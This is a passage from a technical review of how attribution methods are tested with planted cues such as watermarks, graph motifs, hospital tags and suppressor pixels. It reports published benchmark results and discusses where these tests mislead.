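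Yang and colleagues compared nine attribution methods. Those based on gradients or integrated gradients generally did better than GradCAM and a related method, which produce coarser maps. Plain gradients and their variants did best on CIFAR-10, and variants of integrated gradients did best on GTSRB. All nine were better at removing the target label than at restoring the original answer. Yang and colleagues left out LIME and SHAP, which they consider unreliable and slow, so their comparison can't confirm SHAP's lead in the bird experiments.

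They had also used BackX to choose the settings for each group of methods, such as whether to ignore the sign of a score and whether to explain the network's raw outputs or its probabilities. Ignoring the sign helped the plain gradient and its variants, much as the L2 norm did for BERT. But choosing settings and comparing methods on the same benchmark can make the methods look better than they would on a new task.

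Surprisingly, making the watermark more visible didn't help the methods locate it, as measured by trigger recall. Yang and colleagues suggest that an obvious watermark is so easy to learn that the network's weights need little adjustment to detect it. Alternatively, the network may be able to recognise an obvious watermark from a few of its pixels. A faithful map would then highlight only those pixels, and it would score lower on trigger recall for leaving out the rest. The restoration test could help decide between these explanations. If restoring a small part of the watermark brought back the original answer, the network would have been relying on that part rather than the whole.

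## Graphs with planted motifs: when the network uses less than the cue

It is hard to find out which pixels of a watermark a network uses. Finding out which parts of a cue it uses is easier in graphs, where a planted cue can be just five points and the lines between them. Graphs also provide the clearest cases of networks that classify every example correctly without recognising the feature that defines the label.

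### Houses and cycles

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes, much as a molecule consists of atoms and bonds. A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it using the neighbours' lists. To classify a whole graph, the network combines all the nodes' final lists, usually by adding or averaging them, and computes a score for each label from the result.

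Researchers test explanations of these networks by planting motifs, which are small fixed shapes, in graphs. The practice began with GNNExplainer, a 2019 attribution method for graphs, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023). BA-2Motifs, the standard benchmark for classifying whole graphs, contains 1,000 graphs. Each is a random base graph with one motif attached, either a house (a square with a triangle on top) or a cycle of five nodes. The type of motif determines the label, and the motif is the expected explanation.

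The base graphs come from the same random process for both labels, so a network that used only the base graph would be right half the time on average. In *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a network trained on 800 of the graphs classified the other 200 without error. Swapping a house for a cycle must therefore change its answer on nearly every graph. But the network may recognise only one of the two shapes, or only part of one.

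The two motifs also differ by only one edge. A house has five nodes and six edges, and removing the edge shared by its square and triangle leaves a five-node cycle.

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argued that such benchmarks can be unfair to explanation methods. Chaszczewicz summarises four pitfalls they identified. A network may give one answer by default, or it may need only part of a motif. It may perform poorly or have a design that makes it use something else. A trivial explanation may also match the expected one without depending on the network.

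### Cycles as "not houses"

Suppose a network predicts "house" if it detects a house and "cycle" otherwise. It will be right on every graph in BA-2Motifs. If we delete the cycle from a graph, the network will still predict "cycle", so an explanation that marks the cycle as the reason is wrong, even though it gets a full score on the benchmark. Adding an edge across the cycle would change the prediction, because it would turn the cycle into a house. A method that scores only existing edges can't show that the prediction depends on the absence of that edge.

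In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) found a network that works this way. They designed a graph network whose learned components they could convert into decision trees, which made its rule readable. The network was 100% accurate on BA-2Motifs. Its last tree counts the nodes that the network has identified as part of a house, then predicts "house" if there are at least five and "cycle" otherwise.

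They also calculated importance scores from the trees. In a graph with a house, all five of the house's nodes scored highly. In a graph with a cycle, only one of the cycle's nodes did, and Müller and colleagues call this explanation incorrect. However, the low scores for the other four nodes correctly reflect the rule the network uses.

This is strong evidence about that network because the rule comes from its own decision trees, not an attribution map. But the network's design is unusual, so the result doesn't establish how often ordinary graph networks do the same.

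Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, studied eight more common designs with 12 explanation methods. They use "laziness" to describe a network learning only one class. In their Grid-House dataset, positive graphs contain both a house and a three-by-three grid, and negative graphs contain only one of the two. They scored each explanation for plausibility and fidelity. Plausibility measured how well the explanation separated the motifs from the rest of the graph. Fidelity measured whether the highlighted part alone preserved the network's prediction and whether removing it changed the prediction.

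Explanations with higher plausibility also had higher fidelity on positive graphs, but on negative graphs high plausibility usually came with low fidelity. Those explanations highlighted the house or the grid, but the highlighted motif had little effect on the network's prediction. This is consistent with a network that predicts "negative" unless it detects both motifs.

A default answer is natural in Grid-House, where graphs in the negative class lack one motif. It is more surprising in House-Color, another dataset from the same group, where each class has its own motif, an entirely blue house in one and an entirely green house in the other. Yet no method explained the same network with high fidelity in both classes. Longa and colleagues conclude that some networks learned only the blue house and others only the green one.

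That conclusion relies on the explanation methods, which the benchmark is supposed to test. Giving the nodes of the blue house random colours would be a more direct check. A network that had learned to recognise only green houses would still predict "blue".

Researchers still use the original benchmark in the old way. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) treats both the house and the cycle as ground truth and expects successful methods to highlight them.

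### When part of a motif is enough

A network may not need the whole house motif to detect a house in BA-2Motifs. The base graphs contain no closed loops, so a single triangle is enough to identify one. Longa and colleagues point out the same problem in a dataset where the task is to detect a three-by-three grid. Its base graphs contain no squares, so any one of the grid's four squares is enough to identify the grid.

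*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) tested which parts of a house are enough for a trained network. It used BA-Shapes, a single large graph with 80 houses, in which the network classifies each node as the top, shoulder or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. For left-shoulder nodes, the network was nearly always right when it received only the house. It was also nearly always right, and about as certain, when it received only the house's square or only its triangle.

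As with the empty bamboo forests, a part of the house that is enough by itself isn't necessarily what the network uses when the whole house is present.

The uncertainty makes the benchmark's scores hard to interpret. For shoulder nodes, GNNExplainer's top six edges included only 51% of the house's edges on average. GNNExplainer may have missed edges that the network uses, or the network may use only part of the house. Himmelhuber and colleagues also ran the network on the highlighted edges alone, and its answer changed for 19% of the nodes in BA-Shapes, so for at least those nodes GNNExplainer had not found enough of the graph to reproduce the network's answer.

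One of Müller and colleagues' networks certainly used only part of the cue. The Tree-Cycles dataset consists of a binary tree with six-node cycles attached, and the network must classify each node as part of a cycle or part of the tree. Apart from the root, only nodes on cycles have exactly two neighbours, so the network learned to check whether a node's neighbours have two neighbours each. This check takes two rounds of updates, and information travels one edge per round, so a node on a cycle receives nothing from the opposite node, which is three edges away. The network was still 100% accurate. A faithful explanation must leave out the opposite node, but a benchmark that defines the whole cycle as the correct explanation counts this as a mistake.

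### Counting edges instead of finding shapes

A network may not need to detect any shape. In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) calculated the average degree (the average number of neighbours per node) for the graphs in four datasets.

| Dataset | First class | Average degree | Second class | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | Cycle | 2.00 | House | 2.08 |
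| BA2grid | No motif | 1.87–1.93 | Grid | 2.20–2.40 |
| Grid-House | House or grid | 2.06–2.30 | House and grid | 2.34–2.50 |
| House-Color | Blue house | 2.03–2.35 | Green house | 2.03–2.35 |

In the first three datasets, the classes' ranges of average degree don't overlap, so a network could classify every graph correctly from the average degree alone. In BA-2Motifs, every graph has 25 nodes, but those with a cycle have 25 edges and those with a house have 26, so counting the edges is enough.

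Fontanesi and colleagues trained three kinds of network, all of which reached 100% accuracy. They then used AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, to measure how well the attribution scores matched two possible explanations: the motif, and the nodes with more than three neighbours, which raise the average degree. The table shows the results for integrated gradients on BA-2Motifs.

| Network | Match with the motif | Match with well-connected nodes |
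|---|---|---|
| Graph isomorphism network | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Graph convolutional network | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Graph echo state network | 0.78 | 1.00 |

They conclude that the echo state network, whose internal weights stay random, used the average degree, while the isomorphism network used the motif. The convolutional network's scores fit either explanation fairly well. The evidence for the average degree is only suggestive, because well-connected nodes may get high scores just because they influence many others. One could test whether a network relies on the average degree by taking a graph with a cycle and adding an edge between two distant nodes of its base graph. The network should then predict "house" if it counts edges, but not if it detects houses.

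If a network counts edges, even a perfect attribution method would seem to fail. The classes differ only within the motif, but every edge contributes equally to the count, so a faithful explanation would spread its scores over the whole graph. Counting works only because all the base graphs in BA-2Motifs have the same number of edges. Varying this number at random, independently of the motif, would make the count an unreliable predictor of the class.

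A mismatch between the motif and what the network uses can also make a poor method look good. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) describes a network deliberately trained to be biased. A good explanation should reveal the bias, but PGExplainer, a method related to GNNExplainer, produced explanations that closely matched the motifs, much as they did for an unbiased network. These explanations would have scored well on a benchmark that checked only for the motifs.

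Some methods can match a motif without using the trained network. *GraphFramEx* (2022) compared methods for explaining node classification and found that personalised PageRank did best on synthetic benchmarks. PageRank here ranks nodes by how often they are visited by a random walk that keeps restarting at the target node. When the target belongs to a planted house, many of the nearest nodes belong to the same house, so closeness alone gives a good score. A benchmark should include such a baseline, because if a method can't beat it, the method's score is not evidence that its explanations reflect the trained network.

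### Evidence against the answer

An edge can also be important because it counts against the network's answer. Faber and colleagues designed a benchmark to test this. A few nodes are red or blue, the rest are grey, and the network must decide whether a node has more red neighbours or more blue ones. If the node has three red neighbours and one blue, the answer is "red". The edge to the blue neighbour is negative evidence, and edges to grey neighbours are irrelevant.

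He, Mishne and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, trained a simple network to do this perfectly. The edge gradients correctly distinguished all three kinds of edge, but GNNExplainer gave both the negative and the irrelevant edges a score of zero.

The reason is how GNNExplainer scores edges. It gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to support the network's original answer. He, Mishne and colleagues prove that the best weight for an edge is 1 if increasing it always supports the answer, and 0 if increasing it always counts against the answer. A penalty on large weights also pushes the weights of irrelevant edges to 0. In their experiment, GNNExplainer's scores were almost identical to those from a rule that gives 1 to edges with a clearly positive gradient and 0 to all others, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 is a perfect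 match).

They fix this by running GNNExplainer again with the opposite answer as the target. This second run keeps the edges to blue neighbours and drops the others. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first restores the distinction between negative and irrelevant edges.

This wouldn't help with a network that predicts "cycle" whenever it detects no house, because a graph with a cycle contains no house for the second run to find. The remedy Hesse and colleagues used for the missing green pixel is more promising. Here, it would mean explaining the "cycle" output on a graph that contains a house, using a method that allows negative scores. The house should then receive negative scores.

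The proof may also be less relevant to classifying whole graphs, because it requires an edge's gradient to keep the same sign at every weight from 0 to 1. In tests on real datasets, most gradients kept their sign when the networks classified nodes, but almost all changed sign when the networks classified graphs.

### Changing the benchmark

The joint effective region, which contains every position that any version of the cue could alter, partly solves the problem with absence. In a graph with a cycle, it would include the missing edge that would turn the cycle into a house, so a method could mark that edge without losing points. But the region doesn't help when the network uses only part of the cue. Explanations that mark the triangle, the square or the whole house all fall inside it, whichever of them the network uses. If the network counts edges instead, a faithful explanation would fall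 mostly outside the region.

Longa and colleagues consider explanations of a default answer useless and potentially misleading. Excluding the default class from the scores would avoid the problem, but researchers must first identify that class. In House-Color the default class seemed to vary between networks, so researchers would have to test each network, for example by removing or altering the motif.

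Another option is a task that a network can't solve by detecting one motif and giving a default answer when it is absent. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (2025) uses a dataset with four classes: only a house, only a cycle, both or neither. A network that detects only houses can't tell graphs with only a cycle from graphs with neither motif, or graphs with only a house from graphs with both. If the classes are equally large, its accuracy can't exceed 50%. Higher accuracy would show that the network uses more than the presence of a house.

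But the network might still be counting edges. A base graph with no loops has one fewer edge than nodes. Attaching a cycle by a single edge makes the numbers of edges and nodes equal, attaching a house gives one more edge than nodes, and attaching both gives two more. The difference between the two counts identifies all four classes, so this design also needs base graphs with varying numbers of loops.

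*Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) replaces the cycle with a grid to avoid the structure that the house and the cycle share. This only partly solves the problem, because houses and grids both contain squares. A network can also still identify the house from its triangle alone and predict "grid" whenever it finds no triangle.

Himmelhuber and colleagues instead propose adapting the expected explanation to each network by testing various motifs around a node and choosing the one that gives the most certain correct prediction. This avoids requiring the whole house when a triangle is enough. However, it identifies what is enough for the network rather than what the network uses, and it may favour methods such as GNNExplainer, which look for parts of the graph that preserve the prediction.

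Faber and colleagues' infection benchmark makes partial use much harder. Some nodes in a random directed graph are infected, and the network must predict how many steps each node is from the nearest infected one. The expected explanation is the shortest path from an infected node. Because information in a graph network travels only along edges, information about an infection three steps away must pass through all three edges of a path. He, Mishne and colleagues used only nodes with a single shortest path, so each had one correct explanation. They also excluded nodes at least five steps from any infection, which a network can identify by default.

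On the remaining nodes, their own method for finding the most relevant path identified exactly the right path 99.1% of the time, compared with 91.1% for an earlier approximation, so high scores are possible on this benchmark. But when Faber and colleagues tested gradient-based methods, GNNExplainer and another method designed for graphs, none did well on all three of their benchmarks.

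## Watermarks and hospital tags: what control models reveal

Personalised PageRank can find a planted house without using the trained network, because of where the house is. Methods for images may have a similar weakness. A watermark is usually bright with sharp edges, and a saliency map might highlight it for that reason alone. To find out, researchers need a control model, a comparison network trained on images where the watermark is absent or doesn't predict the label. If a method highlights the watermark just as strongly for the control, the highlighting isn't evidence that the original network relies on it.

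Two groups of researchers have made this comparison. Because neither reassigned labels, they couldn't infer from high accuracy alone that a network used the planted cue, so they had to test the trained networks.

### One watermark, three kinds of training

In 2019, an attribution map for a network that sorted pictures of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class than in the other. The case became a standard example of how such maps reveal shortcuts. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether a map would highlight a watermark even if the network did not rely on it.

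They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a pale, translucent logo appears on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it is informative. In the second, it appears on half of each, so it is uninformative. The third has no watermarks. They trained 25 small image networks on each version and tested every network on all three kinds of data. The table gives the average AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

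| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermark | Tested with uninformative watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Uninformative | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained with an informative watermark relied on it, because their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it stopped predicting the animal. Half of the photographs have a watermark in both tests, so the drop can't come from the watermark hiding part of the picture. These networks also used the animals, since the watermark alone would give an AUC of only 0.80.

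Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to every test photograph, once with the watermark and once without it. Two were integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, the version of SHAP used on the bird photographs. The third, deconvolution, runs the network's filters in reverse. The other two were variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output's score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. One variant of LRP had produced the 2019 map.

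They divided the average pixel score under the watermark by the average pixel score in the whole image. A ratio of 1 means the watermarked area gets no special importance. The table gives the results for watermarked photographs, averaged over cats and dogs.

| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
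| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP, ε variant | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP, αβ variant | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

The same area scored about 1.0 to 1.2 in photographs without the watermark. Adding the watermark therefore roughly doubled the area's importance in most cases, whether or not the watermark had predicted the label in training. The watermark scored 1.7 with an edge detector, which uses no network.

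The watermark covers 12% of the image, so these results convert to attribution shares. GradientSHAP assigned the watermark about 22% of the attribution in networks that relied on it and 20% in networks trained with an uninformative one. A developer who sees 22% on a single map cannot tell which kind of network produced it.

Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in the scores each factor explains. Across all three kinds of training, the presence of the watermark in the test photograph explained 45–67% of the variation, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2–3%.

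The second figure slightly understates how well the methods work because it is a share of all the variation, and the presence of the watermark accounts for 61–70% of the variation in that comparison. Informative training explains about 5–10% of the rest. On average, all five methods did give the watermark more importance when it had been informative. The networks also relied on the watermark only partly. The difference might be larger for a network trained on random labels, which can use only the watermark to predict the label.

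The highest scores came from networks that had never seen a watermark. Clark and colleagues take this as evidence that the methods respond mainly to conspicuous parts of an image, whatever the network has learned. The watermark's effect on these networks may also help explain the scores. Adding watermarks lowered their AUC from 0.90 to 0.87, and to 0.85 when most of the watermarks were on dogs. The unfamiliar logo was therefore changing their output, apparently towards "cat", and a faithful map should show some of that effect.

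The networks trained with an uninformative watermark are a better control, because their AUC was 0.89 in every test. But a stable AUC doesn't prove that the watermark left their output unchanged. Every test photograph exists with and without the watermark, so one could measure the change in output directly and compare it with the change in the map.

### The same picture in reversed numbers

Image files normally store bright pixels as large numbers and dark pixels as small ones. Clark and colleagues reversed this encoding, so that 0 stood for the lightest shade and 1 for the darkest, and trained new networks on the reversed images. The images contained the same information as before, and the new networks were about as accurate.

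The maps changed a great deal. GradientSHAP and the ε variant of LRP now gave the watermark's area less importance with the watermark than without it, even for networks that relied on the watermark. Integrated gradients did the same for both groups of networks trained with watermarks. Deconvolution and the αβ variant still gave the watermark extra importance, perhaps because they respond more to edges, which are equally sharp in both codes.

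The formula for integrated gradients helps to explain the reversal. The score of a pixel is

(pixel's value − baseline's value) × average gradient along the path from the baseline to the image

The usual baseline is an image of zeros. In the normal code this image is black, so a pale watermark differs from it greatly and gets a large first factor. In the reversed code zeros mean white, so the watermark is close to the baseline and its scores shrink towards zero. The calculation may be correct both times, but it compares the photograph with a black image in one case and a white one in the other. The developer, however, wants to know what the network would do without the watermark.

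In a separate experiment, the cue was the lightness of the whole picture, which has no outline for a method to highlight. Networks had to distinguish animals from vehicles. For one group of networks, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. These networks' AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness stopped predicting the class.

Darkness was as informative as brightness, so a method that detects reliance should give lightness more importance in both kinds of altered picture. Four of the five methods instead gave it more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, and they did so for the control networks too. Only deconvolution gave lightness slightly more importance in both dark and bright pictures when lightness had been informative in training, but not otherwise. But it had done no better than the other methods on the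 watermark, so its success depends on the cue.

Clark and colleagues used one standard type of network in each experiment and the default settings of every method, and other choices might do better. Nobody seems to have published a reply to their study yet. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) found that correction techniques based on explanations generally removed shortcuts better than other techniques. This doesn't clearly contradict Clark and colleagues, because the most consistent of these techniques doesn't depend on attribution maps. It generates slightly altered images that change the network's answer and adds them to the training data. Delzer and Bender also tested SpRAy, which groups images by their attribution maps, and it worked poorly with complex features and very rare groups.

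### A control for relabelled photographs

These results weaken the positive findings from relabelled data more than the negative ones. On the bird photographs, SHAP put 82% of its attribution inside the watermark's rectangle, and the network was certainly using the watermark. But the watermark was also conspicuous, so without a control nobody can tell how much of the 82% it would have received even if the network had ignored it.

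In the bird experiments, SHAP's share for watermarks rose as the networks became more accurate. The test photographs stayed the same throughout training, so their appearance can't explain the rise. Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible each artifact was, for example by printing the watermark in type from 7 to 15 pixels high. SHAP's share for watermarks rose consistently with visibility, though a good method should find a faint cue just as well if the network is using it. SHAP therefore seems to respond both to what the network has learned and to how visible the watermark is. The other combinations of method and artifact showed no consistent trend with visibility.

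Tossing a second coin for each photograph to decide whether it gets a watermark would make a poor control. Because the labels are random, the control network would have no pattern to learn and could only memorise its training photographs. It would therefore differ from the original network in much more than its use of the watermark.

A second cue would solve this problem. Researchers could place one watermark at the top of a photograph and another at the bottom, using a separate coin toss to decide whether each one appears. One network would train on labels that match the top watermark, and the other on labels that match the bottom one. Both networks could reach high accuracy on photographs that look alike, and each would serve as the other's control. A method that detects reliance should give the top watermark much more importance in the network whose labels match it than in the other network.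 The CN and NC beer reviews already work similarly, with informative articles in one half and uninformative ones in the other.

### Hospital tags on X-rays

In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues selected their test networks and controls by changing the cue and checking whether the answer changed. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished network for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. They also used hand X-rays, from which a network estimates the age group of a child's bones, and photographs of ten dog breeds.

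The three planted cues were a small tag with a hospital's initials, a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each cue appeared in only one class. Among the hand X-rays, for instance, the tag appeared only on those of children who had not reached puberty. All the images kept their true labels.

Adebayo and colleagues measured reliance by adding the cue to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to a class other than the cue's. The score is the fraction of these images for which the network's answer changed to the cue's class. If the network switches to "pre-puberty" on 90 of 100 such X-rays when the tag is added, its score is 0.9. A network counted as relying on a cue if it scored above 0.85. A control network had to score below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

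The score counts only changed answers, so a control network could still shift its output a little whenever it receives a tag.

The researchers then compared each saliency map with an expected map that highlights only the cue. They used the similarity measure from the dog-and-bird experiment, which gives identical images a score of 1. As part of measuring false alarms, they made the same comparison for control networks, whose maps should not resemble the expected one. The table gives the results for images with a tag.

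| Method | Hand X-rays, relying network | Hand X-rays, control | Dog breeds, relying network | Dog breeds, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that keeps only positive signals as it works back through the network. It scored highest for the networks that relied on the tag, but on the dogs it scored higher for the controls, which ignored the tag, than any other method did for the networks that relied on it. The plain gradient matched the expected map better for the dog controls than for the dog networks that relied on the tag. On the knee X-rays, every method scored higher for the networks that relied on the tag, but by at most 0.13.

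When the planted cue was a blurred background, the methods scored only 0.13 to 0.35 on the networks that relied on it. This fits the idea that the methods follow conspicuous features, because blurring removes edges from the background and leaves the sharp subject as the most conspicuous part of the picture.

However, the similarity measure compares whole images, which may exaggerate both findings. A tag is small, so most of the expected map is blank. A map that is nearly blank elsewhere can therefore score well even if it barely highlights the tag. A blurred background fills much more of the expected map, so this advantage disappears. The attribution share would be a better measure because it ignores matching blank areas.

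An engineer who has never seen the tag may also inspect only images without it. On such images, the maps of relying and control networks had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation, which scored 0.64 to 0.75. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the hidden reliance. But by their rule of thumb, a score between 0.2 and 0.4 is only a weak resemblance, so the maps did differ. Comparing two control networks would show whether this difference is larger than usual for separately trained networks. Even if it is, the engineer could hardly learn from a map of an untagged X-ray that a tag is the cause.

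In the final part of the study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants received a warning about possible planted cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Relying network, no warning | Relying network, warning | Control, no warning | Control, warning |
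|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Saliency maps lowered the relying network's median rating by one point compared with predictions alone, but only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores tended to reject it. TCAV can test only concepts that someone has chosen in advance, so it helps only when someone suspects the cue. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a method that proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples.

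### A pixel that helps without predicting anything

Control models show when a method highlights a cue too readily. Relabelled data can also make a method look bad for highlighting pixels outside the cue, even when the network uses those pixels.

Suppose a cue adds 10 to the brightness of one pixel. The background behind that pixel is 50 or 60 with equal probability, and a neighbouring pixel shows the same background without the cue. A coin toss decides the label, and the cue appears only when the label is positive.

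| Label | Neighbour | Marked pixel | Marked pixel minus neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Negative | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Positive | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Positive | 60 | 70 | 10 |

The neighbour alone does not predict the label, because it is equally likely to be 50 or 60 whichever label the image has. Using only the marked pixel allows 75% accuracy, since a value of 60 could mean a bright background without the cue or a dark one with it. A network that subtracts the neighbour from the marked pixel is always right.

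The neighbour is a suppressor, a feature that doesn't predict the label by itself but helps the network read another feature that does. The neighbour's mutual information with the label is zero bits by itself, but half a bit when the marked pixel is already known. Assigning labels at random guarantees that the first value is zero but doesn't prevent the second from being positive.

A correct attribution method can therefore score badly. The gradient of this network is 1 for the marked pixel and −1 for its neighbour, so the attribution share inside the region that the cue alters is 50%. SHAP can score lower if it measures each pixel from that pixel's average (60 for the marked pixel and 55 for the neighbour). In the third row, the marked pixel is at its average and receives no attribution, so all of it goes to the neighbour. Averaged over the four cases, SHAP's attribution share is 33%, although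 the network is perfect and the calculation is exact.

The example follows the structure of Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, who write the two features as

x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η

where z is the signal that determines the label and η is noise. Subtracting gives x₁ − x₂ = z. They then consider a more general case in which the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. If c is the correlation, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in each feature, the best linear classifier weights them in the ratio

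w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂

With a correlation of 0.8 and noise three times as large in x₁ as in x₂, the suppressor gets 2.4 times the weight of the feature that carries the signal. Keeping only the features ranked most important wouldn't solve the problem, because the suppressor would rank first.

Wilming and colleagues worked out that gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and the usual forms of SHAP all give the suppressor some importance in this case. So does a simple version of the deletion test, because removing a suppressor makes the classifier's errors larger. Deletion tests can't settle whether that importance is warranted, since methods score better on them by highlighting the suppressor.

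### Brightness, blur and the rest of the photograph

Suppressors are a counterexample to Zhou and colleagues' claim that features outside the joint effective region "absolutely cannot contribute" to a network's high performance. The neighbouring pixel is independent of the label, yet using it raises accuracy from 75% to 100%. Zhou and colleagues also state that relying on a feature independent of the label harms performance, but this is true only in cases like their example, a white border added to random images.

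Their proof that an accurate network uses the artifact still holds, because a network that doesn't use it can do no better than chance. The problem is that they then expect nearly all the attribution to fall inside the region. This assumes that a network can detect the artifact without using the rest of the image, which is more plausible for some artifacts than for others.

It is least plausible for the brightness artifact, which dims a circle in the middle of the photograph. A dark centre could come from the artifact, or the whole photograph may be dark. The surroundings help distinguish these cases, just as the neighbouring pixel does in the example. However, the network may not need them, because the dimming fades towards the edge of the circle and the rim, which is inside the region, can serve as a comparison. The same reasoning applies to a stripe with shifted colours, which is easier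 to recognise next to the unaltered colours on either side.

The blurring artifact affects everything outside a central circle. A sharp centre would rule out a photograph that is out of focus everywhere, but comparing the centre with its surroundings would often mislead, because many bird photographs naturally show a sharp bird against a soft background. Traces of the blurring itself, such as missing grain, might be a better cue for a network, and they are inside the blurred region.

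Detecting watermarks and noise requires the least information from outside the artifact's region, because most of what surrounds a letter or a randomly coloured pixel is still inside the rectangle or the stripe. Zhou and colleagues' expectation is therefore fairly reasonable for these two artifacts.

SHAP's much lower attribution share for blurring than for watermarks could therefore have several causes. SHAP may be worse at finding blur, it may attribute more to watermarks because they are conspicuous, or the networks may use the centre of the photograph to recognise blurred surroundings. The attribution shares can't separate these explanations, but an experiment could. For the brightness artifact, researchers could take a photograph with a dimmed centre and dim the surroundings by the same amount. If the network's output changes to "negative", the network was comparing the two areas, and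 a faithful map should highlight both.

### Whether a suppressor deserves credit

Researchers disagree about whether an attribution method should highlight a suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes importance as influence on the model's decision from importance as a statistical relation to the label, and argues that a feature should count as important only if it has such a relation. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) accordingly faults many popular methods for assigning importance to suppressors, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) calls the resulting scores false positives.

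The main argument for this view is that people misread the maps. Wilming and colleagues point out that when an explanation marks a feature as important, people often assume it is related to the outcome. For example, a pathologist might look for signs of disease in tissue that the network uses only to correct for staining.

Misreading attribution scores could also lead a developer to repair a network that has no fault. Clark and colleagues note that a network trained with uninformative watermarks may use the watermark's pixels to subtract the watermark from the image of the animal. This would not be a shortcut, and preventing it could lower accuracy. Similarly, they note that a model predicting whether someone will reoffend may be desirable if it uses race only to remove its influence from other features, but an attribution score doesn't distinguish that use from discrimination.

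The argument for crediting suppressors is that the network depends on them. In the example, changing the neighbour's value from 50 to 60 changes the answer in the third row from positive to negative, even though the cue is still in place. If a new camera made neighbouring pixels differ from the background behind the cue, the network would start to fail, and a map that left out the neighbour would not show why. Clark and colleagues accept that changes in a suppressor can harm a network's performance on new data.

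The better choice depends on what the developer wants to know. A developer looking for shortcuts needs to find features that predict the label, and a suppressor is a distraction. One who wants to know which changes would disrupt the network's predictions needs to see the suppressor as well. Zhou and colleagues want users to learn where a network's accuracy comes from. That goal falls between the two, because half of the improvement over guessing in the example requires the neighbour.

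Some methods give suppressors a score of zero. One of them, Pattern, scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output, which measures how much the two rise and fall together across the data. In the example, the covariance is 25 for the marked pixel and 0 for the neighbour. But covariance can be high for a feature that the network doesn't use. If a beer review repeats an article many times and the network uses only the first, every copy still rises and falls with the output, so Pattern would give credit to all of them.

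## What the construction costs in realism

When labels are random, the natural content does not predict them, so high accuracy proves that a network relies on the planted cue. Random labels also make the network unlike the ones developers want to check. In an ordinary network, a shortcut competes with genuine evidence, and it may be faint or matter only in combination with other features. Ordinary networks are also trained to do a useful task, not just to test an explanation method. Any of these differences could change which attribution methods appear to work well, and there is evidence that several of them do.

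### From coin tosses back to true labels

The preservation rate r determines how strongly a photograph's content competes with the cue in predicting the label. At r = 0.5, the bird's species doesn't predict the label. At r = 0.8, a network could reach 80% accuracy from the species alone. At r = 1, every photograph keeps its true label, as in the dataset of dogs on bamboo, so a network could score perfectly without using the cue. Raising r therefore makes the task more natural, but it makes high accuracy weaker evidence that the network relies on the cue.

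Zhou and colleagues trained 120 networks, using six values of r from 0.5 to 1, all five artifacts and four pairs of species. In two of the pairs the species look alike, and in the other two, such as the common tern and the fish crow, they are easy to tell apart. Every network scored above 95%.

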